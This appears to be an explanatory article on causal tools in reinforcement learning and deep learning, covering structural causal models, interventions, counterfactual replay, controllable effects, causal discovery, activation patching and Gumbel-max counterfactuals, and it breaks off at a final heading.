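# Causal tools in deep learning and reinforcement learning, and how an agent can find out what it controls

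## What do cause, intervention and counterfactual mean for a learning agent?

Causal inference is the part of statistics and computer science that studies causes and their effects, such as whether a drug cures a disease, what a new law would change, or which of two drivers caused an accident. Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) point out in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* that the two fields developed separately, although both study what would happen if someone acted differently. Since about 2018, researchers have applied the main ideas of causal inference to reinforcement learning and to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. One use of these ideas is to find out which changes in an agent's surroundings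 its own actions caused and which would have happened anyway.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

At each step of reinforcement learning, the agent picks an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives an observation and a numerical reward. The state is the full condition of the environment at that moment, and the observation is the part of it that reaches the agent, such as the pixels of a game screen. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that researchers often assume for simplicity that the observation reveals the whole state. They call this kind of problem a Markov decision process, or a partially observable Markov decision process if some of the state is hidden. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. A policy may involve chance, for instance choosing "left" with probability 0.7 and "right" with probability 0.3.

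The agent tries to maximise the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards usually counting for less. If the rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … Since the future is uncertain, algorithms work with expected returns, and *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) gives the two usual forms. The state value V(s) is the expected return if the agent follows its policy from state s. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The advantage of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better or worse it is than what the policy would achieve on average from the same state.

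In many tasks, reward is rare. Corcoll and Vicente (2020), in *Disentangling causal effects for hierarchical reinforcement learning*, built a small grid world whose hardest task is to pick up a ball, put it in a chest and walk to a target square. The agent earns a reward only at the end. With reward this sparse, an agent that acts at random learns almost nothing, even from a lot of experience. A common remedy is intrinsic reward, which the agent generates for itself, for example when it reaches a new state. Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente (2021), in *Did I do that?*, note that some of the best exploration methods of the time rewarded agents for discovering new ways to control their environment. Such a reward requires a way to distinguish what the agent controls from what moves on its own, which is a causal question.

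### Structural causal models

The standard formal tool for such questions is the structural causal model, a set of equations that computes each variable from its direct causes and an independent noise term. The noise stands for everything the equations leave out. In the definition Bareinboim and colleagues use, the model consists of background variables, variables inside the model, a function for each inside variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. All the randomness comes from the background variables, and once their values are set, the functions determine the rest.

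The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates the idea with a model of a gas grill without noise. The gas level equals the knob setting if someone has connected the gas, the flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter, and the meat cooks according to the flame. With the knob at 3, the flame is high and the meat comes out well done. Suppose someone then pours kerosene into the grill and lights a low flame with a match. This is an intervention, which sets a variable by force and cuts the link to its usual causes. In the model, "flame = 1" replaces the equation for the flame, and the other equations stay the same. The meat comes out rare, but the gas level remains at 3 because an intervention changes only what lies downstream of it. The notation for setting X to x in this way is do(x).

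An agent's environment fits the same mould. One step of it reads

next state = f(state, action, noise)

or s′ = f(s, a, u) for short. Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, show that such a rewriting is always possible, even for partially observable problems, with the policy as one more equation that produces the action. To run a different policy is then to intervene on that equation and leave the environment's equations alone.

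### Seeing, doing and imagining in a small grid world

In this example, an agent stands on a grid with a box directly to its left and free floor beyond the box. Its actions are left, right and stay. The action left moves the agent and the box one square left, except that one time in ten the box sticks and neither moves. Elsewhere on the grid, a spider walks one square left or right at each step. A coin flip decides its direction, and the agent's actions don't affect it. The spider is a distractor, a part of the observation that changes on its own. The noise u has two components here, the spider's coin flip and whether the box would stick if pushed.

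Suppose the learner starts from recordings of a human player. The player's screen showed which way the spider was about to walk, but the recordings leave this out. The player usually walked the same way as the spider, going left 80% of the time when the spider was about to go left and only 20% of the time otherwise. In these recordings, the box moves after 90% of the player's "left" actions, and the spider goes left after 80% of them. The data therefore contain a strong link between the player's action and the spider's movement.

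It is another matter what follows if someone makes the agent move left. The player's habit drops out of the model, and "action = left" takes its place. The box still moves 90% of the time, but the spider now goes left only half the time, as its coin dictates. The coin flip was a confounder, a variable that influences both the action and another variable, so that the two are correlated without one causing the other. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, write out where the two answers part. They do it for expected reward, and for any outcome y with a hidden variable u the formulas are

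P(y | s, a) = Σᵤ P(y | s, a, u) P(u | s, a)

P(y | s, do(a)) = Σᵤ P(y | s, a, u) P(u | s)

Only the last factor differs. In the recordings, "left" is evidence about the coin, so the weight on a left-going spider rises to 0.8. Under the intervention, the action is not evidence about the coin, so the weight stays at 0.5.

This kind of gap can reverse a conclusion. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, patients' ages are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1, and physicians give treatment A to everyone aged 0.8 or over and treatment B to everyone else. Patients on A recover if their age is below 0.4, while on B the limit is lower, say 0.2. In the records, nobody on A recovers, because they are all too old, while a quarter of those on B do. Someone choosing by the records would therefore choose B, even though 40% of patients would recover if everyone got A and only 20% if everyone got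 B.

If the agent picks its actions at random, no hidden factor can influence both the action and the outcome. Medical trials assign drugs at random for the same reason. A hidden factor may still influence both if the data were recorded from other players or policies, or if the actions depend on things missing from the learner's observations.

Suppose that at one time step the agent moved left, the box moved, and the spider went left too. What would have happened at that time step if the agent had stayed still? This question is counterfactual because it is about the same case, with the same noise, under a different action. Answering it takes three steps.

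1. Infer the noise from what happened. The box moved, so it did not stick. The spider went left, so its coin came up left.
2. Replace the action. "Left" gives way to "stay", and the other equations remain.
3. Predict again with the inferred noise. The agent and the box stay where they were, and the spider still goes left.

A plain intervention draws fresh noise, so the spider goes left with probability one half. In the counterfactual, that probability is one, because the coin that decided the spider's direction has already landed. The agent must infer the noise before it replaces the action, because what it saw is evidence about the actual step, in which the action was unchanged.

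Sometimes what the agent saw doesn't change the answer to a counterfactual question. If the agent stayed still and we ask whether the box would have moved had the agent gone left, none of its observations show whether the box would have stuck, so the answer remains 90%. Bareinboim and colleagues call the three activities seeing, doing and imagining, and arrange them in a hierarchy. For a driver, seeing means learning about the state of the road from an observation, doing means working out whether braking hard will avoid an accident, and imagining means working out whether braking prevented one.

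### Why imagining needs more than good predictions

A learner with perfect knowledge of P(s′ | s, do(a)) cannot always answer counterfactual questions about its actions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Ted worked with asbestos and developed lung cancer. Among people like him, the lung cancer rate is 11% with exposure and 6% without. These rates alone don't determine how likely it is that Ted would have stayed healthy without the asbestos.

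Suppose that of a hundred such people, six would get cancer whether or not they were exposed, five would get it only if exposed, and the rest would never get it. If all hundred are exposed, eleven fall ill, five of them because of the asbestos, so the answer is 5/11, or about 45%. Now suppose instead that eleven would get cancer only if exposed, six others, oddly, only if unexposed, and the rest never. The rates are again 11% and 6%, but the answer is 100%. An experiment that measures only the two rates can't distinguish between these populations. Getting a single number requires assumptions about the mechanism, meaning f and the noise.

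If the agent sees the full state and the environment is deterministic, predicting the result of an intervention and answering a counterfactual are the same task. A correct prediction for the action the agent didn't take is already the counterfactual. Corcoll and Vicente assume deterministic transitions in their experiments. The assumption fails if the environment contains a spider that wanders at random, and a method that compares actions then has to deal with the noise.

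### The missing outcome

The fundamental problem of causal inference, as Holland (1986) named it in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, underlies all of this. The effect of a treatment on one individual is the difference between the outcome with the treatment and the outcome with some alternative, and we can't observe both. For example, a fourth grader who spends the year on a new arithmetic course can't also spend it on the old one. Holland also stressed that an effect is always relative to another cause. An agent's move to the left has an effect only compared with staying, moving right, or some mixture of the alternatives.

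Holland described two ways around the problem, both of which rest on assumptions that nobody can test directly. The "scientific" one assumes that conditions stay the same. For example, someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on assumes the room would otherwise have stayed dark. The "statistical" one estimates an average effect over many individuals instead of the effect on a single individual. A researcher with a simulator can do better than either by saving the simulator's state, then restoring it with the same random numbers to try each action in turn. An agent in ordinary training can't make this comparison because it takes one action per step and sees only the result of that action.

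The agent therefore has to get the missing outcomes from a model. A forward model is a network that predicts the next state or observation from the present one and the action, so it can predict the outcome of each available action from the same state. It is the simplest kind of world model, a learned model of the environment that an agent uses to predict and plan. Training usually applies Holland's statistical solution implicitly. For example, a forward model trained on randomly chosen actions to minimise squared error will predict that the spider moves zero squares, because that is the average of its moves, even though the spider never stays still.

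An inverse model is a network that uses the observations before and after a step to predict which action the agent took. It does not predict what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Researchers who use it to study control hope instead that the features it uses to recognise the action are the ones the action affects.

### Causing in general and causing this time

"Smoking causes cancer" is a claim of type causation, which relates kinds of events. "Thirty years of smoking caused David's cancer" is a claim of actual causation, which relates particular events that occurred. Similarly, "moving left pushes boxes" is a claim of type causation, while "my move just now pushed this box" is a claim of actual causation. An agent needs claims of actual causation to assign credit to its own past actions.

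The obvious test for actual causation is counterfactual. A push caused a box to move if the box would have stayed put without the push. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces the test's modern form to the philosopher David Lewis, who wrote in 1973 that "we think of a cause as something that makes a difference". The test usually works, but it fails when a backup would have produced the same effect. For example, a motor beside the box might shove it left whenever the agent fails to. When the agent pushes, the motor stays idle and the box moves. Without the push, the motor would have moved the box, so the test gives the result that the push didn't cause the movement, even though the agent plainly moved the box.

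*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) uses structural equations to define actual causes in a way that handles such examples. Halpern's later version lets us hold some variables at their actual values while changing the suspected cause. If we hold the motor idle, as it in fact was, and remove the push, the box stays where it is, so the push counts as a cause. If the agent and the motor had both shoved the box at once, each with enough force to move it alone, we would have to remove both shoves to keep it in place, and each would count as part of the cause. No definition so far agrees with intuition in every case. Several authors also distinguish normal from abnormal events, a distinction that matters in human judgements of blame too.

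### Controllable and controlled

Corcoll and colleagues use these ideas to work out what an agent controls. They start with the total effect, which is the whole change between two consecutive states or observations, whatever caused it. For the grid world, with the spider's coin at left and a box that does not stick, the total effects of one step are as follows. Each number is a change in horizontal position, with left as negative.

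| Action | Agent | Box | Spider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Right | +1 | 0 | −1 |

A feature is controllable in the present state if the choice among available actions can affect it, meaning its column contains more than one value. The agent's position and the box pass this test, and the spider fails it. The test requires the same noise in every row. If a model drew a new coin flip for each action, the spider's column would often contain both −1 and +1, and the spider would wrongly appear controllable.

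A feature that is controllable in a given situation is controllable whichever action the agent takes. A box beside the agent is controllable even if the agent stays still, because moving left would have shifted it. Corcoll and colleagues warn that an agent with an intrinsic reward for controllable features would receive it for almost every action in almost every state.

The controlled effect is the part of the total effect that we attribute to the action the agent took. When the agent pushes the box, it controls the box's movement, but when it stands beside the box and does nothing, it controls no change in the box. To find the controlled effect, we subtract a baseline, the outcome with which the actual one is compared, from the total effect. If the baseline were always the outcome of "stay", the controlled effect would leave out the health an agent loses by staying still while an enemy walks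 up to it, because staying would be compared with itself.

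## Which causal tools are used on neural networks themselves?

In causal research, neural networks can learn which variables in the world cause which, and they can also be the system a researcher intervenes on. Much of today's work in both areas goes back to ideas researchers tried around 2019.

### Telling cause from effect by the speed of relearning

Rain causes people to open umbrellas, but records of how often the two occur together don't show which causes which. A model can represent the records as P(rain) and P(umbrella | rain), or as P(umbrella) and P(rain | umbrella), and both versions fit equally well. In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) proposed inferring the causal direction from which version adapts faster when the distribution changes.

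Suppose it rains on 20% of days, and a passer-by has an umbrella open 90% of the time when it rains and 10% of the time when it doesn't. The weather then changes so that it rains on 60% of days, but people's habits stay the same.

| Model | Stored probability | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain → umbrella | Rain | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Rain → umbrella | Umbrella, if it rains | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Rain → umbrella | Umbrella, if it doesn't rain | 0.10 | 0.10 |
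| Umbrella → rain | Umbrella | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Umbrella → rain | Rain, if there is an umbrella | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Umbrella → rain | Rain, if there is no umbrella | 0.03 | 0.14 |

The model with the true direction has one number to relearn, and the other has three. If each variable has N possible values, the counts are N − 1 and N² − 1, or 9 and 99 for N = 10. In 10,000 simulations with ten values per variable, the model with the true direction adapted faster. The gap was widest during the first 10 to 20 examples, and with enough data both models were equally good.

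The learner can use this gap as a training signal. It keeps a number γ and treats σ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ)), which lies between 0 and 1, as its belief that A causes B. After each short episode of adaptation, it computes Δ, the log-likelihood of the new data under the A → B model minus that under the B → A model. The gradient of its loss is

σ(γ) − σ(γ + Δ)

so gradient descent raises the belief whenever A → B predicted better. In the experiments of Bengio and colleagues, the belief rose from 0.5 to about 1 within 500 episodes.

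The learner doesn't need to know what changed, which would suit an agent that shares its environment with others, but the method's success depends on what changed. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues, 2020) showed that the number of parameters to relearn matters less than how far they have to move. If the cause changes and each variable has K values, the model with the wrong direction starts at least K times as far from its new optimum as the model with the true direction, measured in squared distance. If the effect stops depending on the cause, as when someone hands out umbrellas by lottery, the model with the wrong direction can start closer to its optimum and adapt faster. In one of the paper's two simulated settings it usually did, although the model with the true direction still adapted faster on average over an even mix of changes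 to cause and effect.

How quickly a model adapts is therefore a clue to causal direction, but not a reliable test. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) found that causal models adapted only slightly faster than other modular models. *Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (2026) proposes a related clue, that a network trains faster in the true causal direction than in the reverse.

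### Learning a graph when nobody says what changed

With more variables, the number of possible causal graphs grows explosively. Ke, Bilaniuk and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Neural Causal Models from Unknown Interventions*, avoid listing them all by keeping a separate belief for each possible arrow. They also train one small network per variable to predict it from its supposed causes. Their algorithm repeats three phases:

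1. It draws graphs at random according to its current beliefs and trains the networks on ordinary data. Each network sees only the variables that the drawn graph lists as causes.
2. The simulator changes the mechanism of one variable without revealing which. The algorithm guesses that it is the variable whose predictions have become worst. It then scores a new batch of graphs by how well they predict the other variables.
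3. It shifts its beliefs towards the arrows in the graphs that scored well. The simulator undoes the change, and the cycle starts again.

The score leaves out the changed variable because its values no longer come from its old mechanism, so a bad prediction of that variable is not evidence against a graph.

The guess in phase 2 was right 95% of the time with three variables and 71% of the time with eight. The algorithm recovered a chain of 13 variables without error in all five runs. It made seven errors on a 13-variable graph with every possible arrow, and six on a standard 11-variable model of protein signalling. The best competing methods made 16 and 17 errors on these two graphs. These results depend on the strong assumptions that the learner observes every variable, all values are discrete, and each intervention affects only one variable. Even then, Ke and colleagues have no proof that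 the algorithm will find the true graph.

Later work on larger graphs also shows how much interventions help. *Large-Scale Targeted Cause Discovery via Learning from Simulated Data* (2024) trained a network on simulated systems and tested it on gene regulation in the bacterium *E. coli*. Without interventions, the network got the direction of known causal links right 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With interventions on every gene, it predicted the directions accurately.

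### When the variables are hidden too

An agent that sees only pixels has no list of variables such as "position of the box". Causal representation learning means learning such variables, and the causal relations between them, from raw observations. In an early attempt, Bengio and colleagues mixed two variables by a rotation, and their learner found both the causal direction and a rotation that undid the mixing, though it had only a single angle to learn for that rotation.

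The task is generally impossible without further assumptions. For example, if two hidden variables are independent and follow the same bell curve, rotating the pair leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so no amount of data can distinguish the real variables from mixtures of them. Even under favourable assumptions, a learner recovers the variables only up to some ambiguity. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes two degrees of ambiguity. In the better case, each learned coordinate matches one true variable, but the order and scale of the coordinates are arbitrary. In the weaker case, the learner separates only groups of variables. It might separate the box from the spider in the grid world but mix the box's horizontal and vertical positions.

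How much a learner can recover depends mainly on which changes it sees. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) summarises a basic result for linear models: one perfect intervention on each hidden variable is enough and, in the worst case, necessary. A perfect, or hard, intervention is the do(x) kind, while a soft one only changes how the variable depends on its causes and usually gives the learner less information. According to *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025), when interventions target several unknown variables at once, a learner can still recover each variable up to order and scale from hard interventions, but soft ones leave each variable mixed with its direct and indirect causes.

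Pairs of observations from before and after an unknown intervention can also be enough if the noise is the same in both. Such a pair is in effect a counterfactual comparison, so collecting one usually requires a simulator.

Two papers from 2026 relax some of these demands. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* doesn't require interventions on single variables, as long as the mechanisms change enough between environments. The recovered variables may still contain a mixture of their neighbours in the graph. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* needs no interventions if the hidden variables are discrete and the links from hidden to observed variables are sparse. Both results assume the full distribution of the data is known, so they don't guarantee that a network will find the variables from a limited number of screenshots.

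An agent's own actions are the obvious source of informative changes, since each action usually affects only a few things at once. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025) describes actions in reinforcement learning as one kind of sparse perturbation of hidden variables.

### Measuring what an input does to the output

A trained network is itself a structural causal model, because each layer computes its values from the layer before. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, used this to measure how much an input x contributes to an output y. Their average causal effect is

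ACE(x = α) = E[y | do(x = α)] − baseline

The first term is the average output when we set x to α and let the other inputs vary as they do in the data. The baseline is the average of the first term over all the values we might set x to, and it plays the same role as the baseline in the controlled effect of an action. The calculation assumes that the inputs don't cause one another, so setting one doesn't change the distribution of the others. The inputs may still share a hidden cause.

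The function y = ab shows how the method differs from earlier ones. Integrated Gradients, a widely used method, adds up the output's gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one. If the reference point is a = 2, b = 2, the contribution of a = 3 is about 3.5 when b is 5, but about 51 when b is 100. The average causal effect of a = 3 doesn't depend on the present value of b. If a ranges evenly from 0 to 4, so that its average is 2, and b averages 10, the effect is 3 × 10 − 2 × 10 = 10.

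Chattopadhyay and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it means that the measure describes what an input does in general (type causation), not what it does in a particular case (actual causation). If b is 0, changing a makes no difference to the output, yet the average causal effect of a = 3 is still 10.

One experiment used a small recurrent network trained on sequences in which the first three inputs determined the correct label. Integrated Gradients gave all three some credit, while the average causal effect gave the third none. These attributions were checked by replacing each input in turn with random noise in a million sequences. Noise in the first input changed 1,956 predictions, in the second 9, and in the third none. The network had learned to ignore the third input, so the average causal effect was correct about the network even though that input mattered in the task.

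*Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) extends the measure to inputs that affect one another, and splits the effect into a direct part and a part that passes through other inputs. *Neural Networks Decoded* (2024) adapts the measure to compare whole distributions of outputs instead of averages.

### Replacing activations inside a network

Much current work intervenes on a network's activations, the numbers that its internal units compute. A researcher can avoid the fundamental problem of causal inference by running the same network on the same input twice, with and without the intervention. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) observe in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that only the amount of computation required limits such experiments.

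The two basic operations are ablation and activation patching. Ablation removes a component to test whether a behaviour needs it. Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another to test whether those activations are enough to produce the behaviour. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) traces one strand of this work to a 2020 study by Vig and colleagues, who followed gender bias through the layers of a language model.

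Researchers also use patching to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. Geiger and colleagues discuss a task in which a network must say whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Suppose both pairs match, so the answer is yes. If we replace the first pair's result with the result from an input whose first pair differs, the algorithm's answer becomes no. If the network implements this algorithm, copying the corresponding activations from that input should also change its answer to no.

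Those activations are hard to find. A 2024 study of a network trained on this task found no group of units that held the intermediate results. The researchers found these results only after they rotated the layer's activations, which means treating the activations as a point in space and choosing new axes. Their method, distributed alignment search, trains the rotation until the patches have the effects the algorithm predicts.

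### What a successful patch proves

This training step is disputed, because a sufficiently flexible map can produce the desired effects whatever the network does. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under mild assumptions and with no limit on the map, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for it. They also tried such maps on language models with random weights, which couldn't complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the right name. Patching them still produced the outputs the algorithm predicted 100% of the time.

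*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that restricting the maps to linear ones isn't a sufficient safeguard. The restriction had looked reasonable because, with linear maps, near-perfect matches appeared only in the fully trained model. Suppose one direction in activation space distinguishes sentences about men from sentences about women, while another controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the two, and patching then makes it look as if the model follows the absurd rule that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such a map in a real language model.

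Their second case could easily have convinced a researcher. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one to get 91, and without the carry they would get 81. Using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, the researchers seemed to find a "carry" variable in the language model Llama 3.1 8B that changed answers in this way. But when they removed the two dimensions involved, the model's accuracy on additions fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model barely relied on the supposed variable, but it isn't conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

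Researchers disagree about whether such findings discredit the method. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues warned that a patch can work through directions that have no effect in normal use. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may partly overlap with directions that later layers ignore, so a patch that uses them isn't necessarily misleading. Geiger and colleagues argue that which maps are permissible should depend on what the explanation is for, and that this question is best studied together with generalisation and prediction.

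A successful patch shows that the new activations can change the output. Concluding that the network normally computes its answer through them requires further assumptions, such as that patching doesn't switch on a parallel pathway that is normally inactive. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in this field, recommends that researchers state these assumptions openly.

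## What can an agent learn by replaying a past episode with different actions?

An agent can replay a past episode in a model, keeping the circumstances the same and changing the actions, though it can't rerun the episode itself as a researcher can rerun a network. Buesing and colleagues used this idea in a learning algorithm called counterfactually-guided policy search. They illustrate it with Alice, who chose one of two job offers and has since learned more about both companies. She can use what she has learned to work out how the other job would have gone and choose better next time.

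An agent that practises in a simulator needs less real experience, but if the simulator is flawed, the agent can learn habits that fail in the real environment. Buesing and colleagues' algorithm is meant to reduce this risk by starting each simulation from a real past episode.

### How the replay works

Buesing and colleagues write the environment as a structural causal model and call its noise the scenario. For Alice, the scenario includes the working conditions at the two companies. In a puzzle game it is the level, which the player may see only in part. Learning repeats four steps:

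1. The agent plays real episodes and stores its observations and actions.
2. A network infers the scenario behind each stored episode. It uses the whole episode, so it has information that the agent lacked when it made its early moves.
3. The model reruns the episode from the inferred scenario, with a different policy choosing the actions.
4. Training makes the actions in successful replays more likely. A replay with return G gets a weight proportional to e^G, with a correction if a policy other than the current one produced it.

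One might expect bias, since the agent practises only on scenarios it has already met. With a perfect model there is none, because the agent's policy has no influence on which scenarios occur. If 30% of all levels have a box in the top row, then 30% of the inferred levels will too, averaged over many episodes. If u is the scenario and h a recorded episode, then

Σₕ P(h) P(u | h) = P(u)

The left side is the distribution of scenarios in the replays, and the right side is the true distribution. Overall, the replays therefore have the same distribution as new episodes under the new policy.

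With a perfect model, replaying past episodes is no more accurate on average than simulating episodes from scratch. Replaying helps when the rules of the environment are easy to model but realistic scenarios are hard to invent. Simulating from scratch requires a good model of P(u), the distribution of scenarios, and if that model is poor, the agent trains on situations that never occur. Inferring a scenario from a real episode is easier, because the episode rules out most of the unrealistic ones.

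### A test with hidden puzzles

Buesing and colleagues tested the algorithm on Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Their version had a 10 by 10 grid, three boxes and episodes of 50 steps. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed onto a target, lost 1 for each box it pushed off, and earned 10 more for solving the level. At each step, every tile outside a small window around the agent appeared blank with probability 0.9, so the agent had to combine what it saw over many steps to work out the layout.

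Every level in the game is solvable, a property that is hard for a network to learn because one box against the wrong wall can make an otherwise normal-looking level unsolvable. A network trained to generate levels from scratch produced many unsolvable ones, even after an extensive search for better settings.

The first experiment estimated how well three policies would perform without running them in the real game. The policies ranged from almost perfect to almost random, and the recorded episodes came from an agent that moved at random. Estimates based on invented levels had large errors. The errors shrank as the network was given more steps of each recorded episode, and with all 50 steps the estimates were accurate. Importance sampling, a standard alternative that reweights recorded returns by how likely the new policy was to produce them, had a relative error above 0.8 for all three policies.

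In the second experiment, the agent learned a policy from ten replays of each inferred level. It did better than an agent trained on invented levels, an agent whose levels came from a network that saw only the first observation, and a standard model-free algorithm with the same amount of real experience.

However, the researchers gave the method the true rules for how the game changes, what the agent observes and how it scores. They also gave the inference network the hidden levels during training, though not during testing. A pre-trained expert chose a shrinking share of the actions in the replays. The agent that trained on invented levels had all of this help except the hindsight, so comparing the method with that agent is a fair test of the main idea. The comparison with the standard algorithm is less fair, because that algorithm wasn't given the rules.

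Buesing and colleagues say that more research is needed to show whether an agent can learn a good enough model without such help. If the agent infers the wrong scenario, it may attribute bad luck to its own actions and overestimate how well other actions would have worked. The method also assumes that no hidden factor influenced both the recorded actions and their outcomes.

### What recorded data leave open

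Replaying an episode is harder in a random environment than in Sokoban, where a move in a given position always has the same result. The agent must also infer how chance would have affected an action it didn't take. Recorded data aren't enough to determine this, just as the cancer rates weren't enough to determine whether asbestos made Ted ill.

Suppose actions A and B each succeed half the time. An agent that always takes A is considering a switch to B. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, uses the same numbers for two versions of a website, each of which gets half its visitors to click. All three of these populations fit the data:

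| If the outcomes are | Both succeed | Only A succeeds | Only B succeeds | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Independent | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Always opposite | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Switching to B turns success into failure in the cases where only A succeeds, which could be anywhere from none to half of all cases. Even a randomised trial can't narrow this range, because it doesn't show the same person's outcomes both with and without treatment (*Path-specific harm decomposition*, 2026).

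If A succeeds with probability p and B with probability q, the share of cases that the switch harms lies between two limits:

max(0, p − q) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p, 1 − q)

Information about the circumstances can tighten these limits. Suppose half the cases are easy and half are hard, the agent can tell which is which, and both actions succeed in 90% of easy cases and 10% of hard ones. Each action still succeeds half the time overall, but the switch can now harm at most 10% of each kind, and therefore at most 10% of all cases instead of 50%. Kallus proved that the data determine the exact share harmed only if, in almost every situation where the choice changes, the outcome of at least one of the two actions is certain.

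The box in the grid world meets this condition because it never moves if the agent stays still, so if it moves when the agent pushes it, the push made the difference. The spider doesn't meet it, because it goes left half the time whatever the agent does. The natural explanation is that the agent has no effect on the spider, but the same data would come from a world in which a hidden coin flip picks between two rules. On heads, the spider goes left if the agent pushes and right if the agent stays still. On tails, the directions are reversed. The agent's choice would then decide the spider's direction at every step, but no record of actions and outcomes could reveal it. Calling the spider a distractor therefore requires an assumption about the mechanism.

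Some researchers doubt that single cases should matter for decisions. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) contrasts two standards for judging a treatment. A treatment is harmful by the interventionist standard if more people in some recognisable group would die with it than without it, which a trial can measure. It is harmful by the counterfactual standard if it would kill anyone who would otherwise have lived, even if it saves many others.

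Counterfactually-guided policy search can still estimate average returns despite this problem. The equation for scenarios holds for any causal model that matches the environment's transition probabilities, so all such models give the same average. But they give different results for individual episodes, and therefore for which of its actions an agent should regret.

### The Gumbel-max model

The usual solution is to assume a particular structure for the noise. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) starts with an example that has four possible outcomes. The agent took one action and got outcome 2, and we want to know what outcome another action would have led to.

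| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability under the other action | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

One way to simulate such an environment is to divide a line from 0 to 1 into one segment per outcome, each as long as that outcome's probability, and pick a random point. If the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, outcome 2 means that the point fell between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the other action, the same point would have produced outcome 3. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, it would have produced outcome 4 instead. Both orders reproduce every probability in the table, so no experiment could show which is right.

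There is no obvious reason for outcome 2 to turn into outcome 3, though, because the other action makes 3 less likely and leaves 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag rule out such changes with a condition called counterfactual stability. It allows the observed outcome to change into another only if the new action multiplies the other outcome's probability by a larger factor than the observed outcome's. In the example, this leaves outcomes 2 and 4 as possible answers.

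The Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It works like a race in which outcome j gets the score

log pⱼ + gⱼ

and the highest score wins. Here pⱼ is the outcome's probability and gⱼ is a random number from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. With this distribution, each outcome wins with exactly its own probability. To answer a counterfactual question, the model draws many sets of random numbers and keeps those in which the observed outcome wins. It then reruns the race with the same random numbers and the other action's probabilities. In the example, outcome 2 stays the same in about 77% of the reruns and becomes outcome 4 in the rest.

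Stability alone doesn't determine these percentages. It also allows a model that fits both rows of the table, in which outcome 2 always stays the same and some cases of outcomes 1 and 3 become outcome 4. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) notes that the Gumbel-max model is the only choice if we also assume that outcomes arise from a race of this kind, with independent noise for each competitor. In *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021) instead choose a model for a practical purpose, training one from a wider family to make estimates of treatment effects less noisy. All models in the family make the same predictions about interventions and differ only in their counterfactuals.

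With two possible outcomes, the Gumbel-max model assumes that changing the action leaves the outcome the same as often as the probabilities allow. If actions A and B each succeed half the time, the model therefore implies that switching between them never turns a success into a failure, but this conclusion comes entirely from the assumption.

A model's counterfactuals can still be useful for finding mistakes, even when they are wrong. Oberst and Sontag simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and trained a treatment policy on 1,000 recorded cases that left out blood glucose and diabetes. Three evaluation methods, including their own, rated this policy above the simulated doctors, although it was worse. The researchers then looked at the 10% of cases in which a patient had died but the model predicted survival under the new policy. In one such case, they found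 that the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model wrongly predicted survival because it had learned that patients usually go home if treatment stops while their other vital signs are normal.

### The price of a wrong assumption

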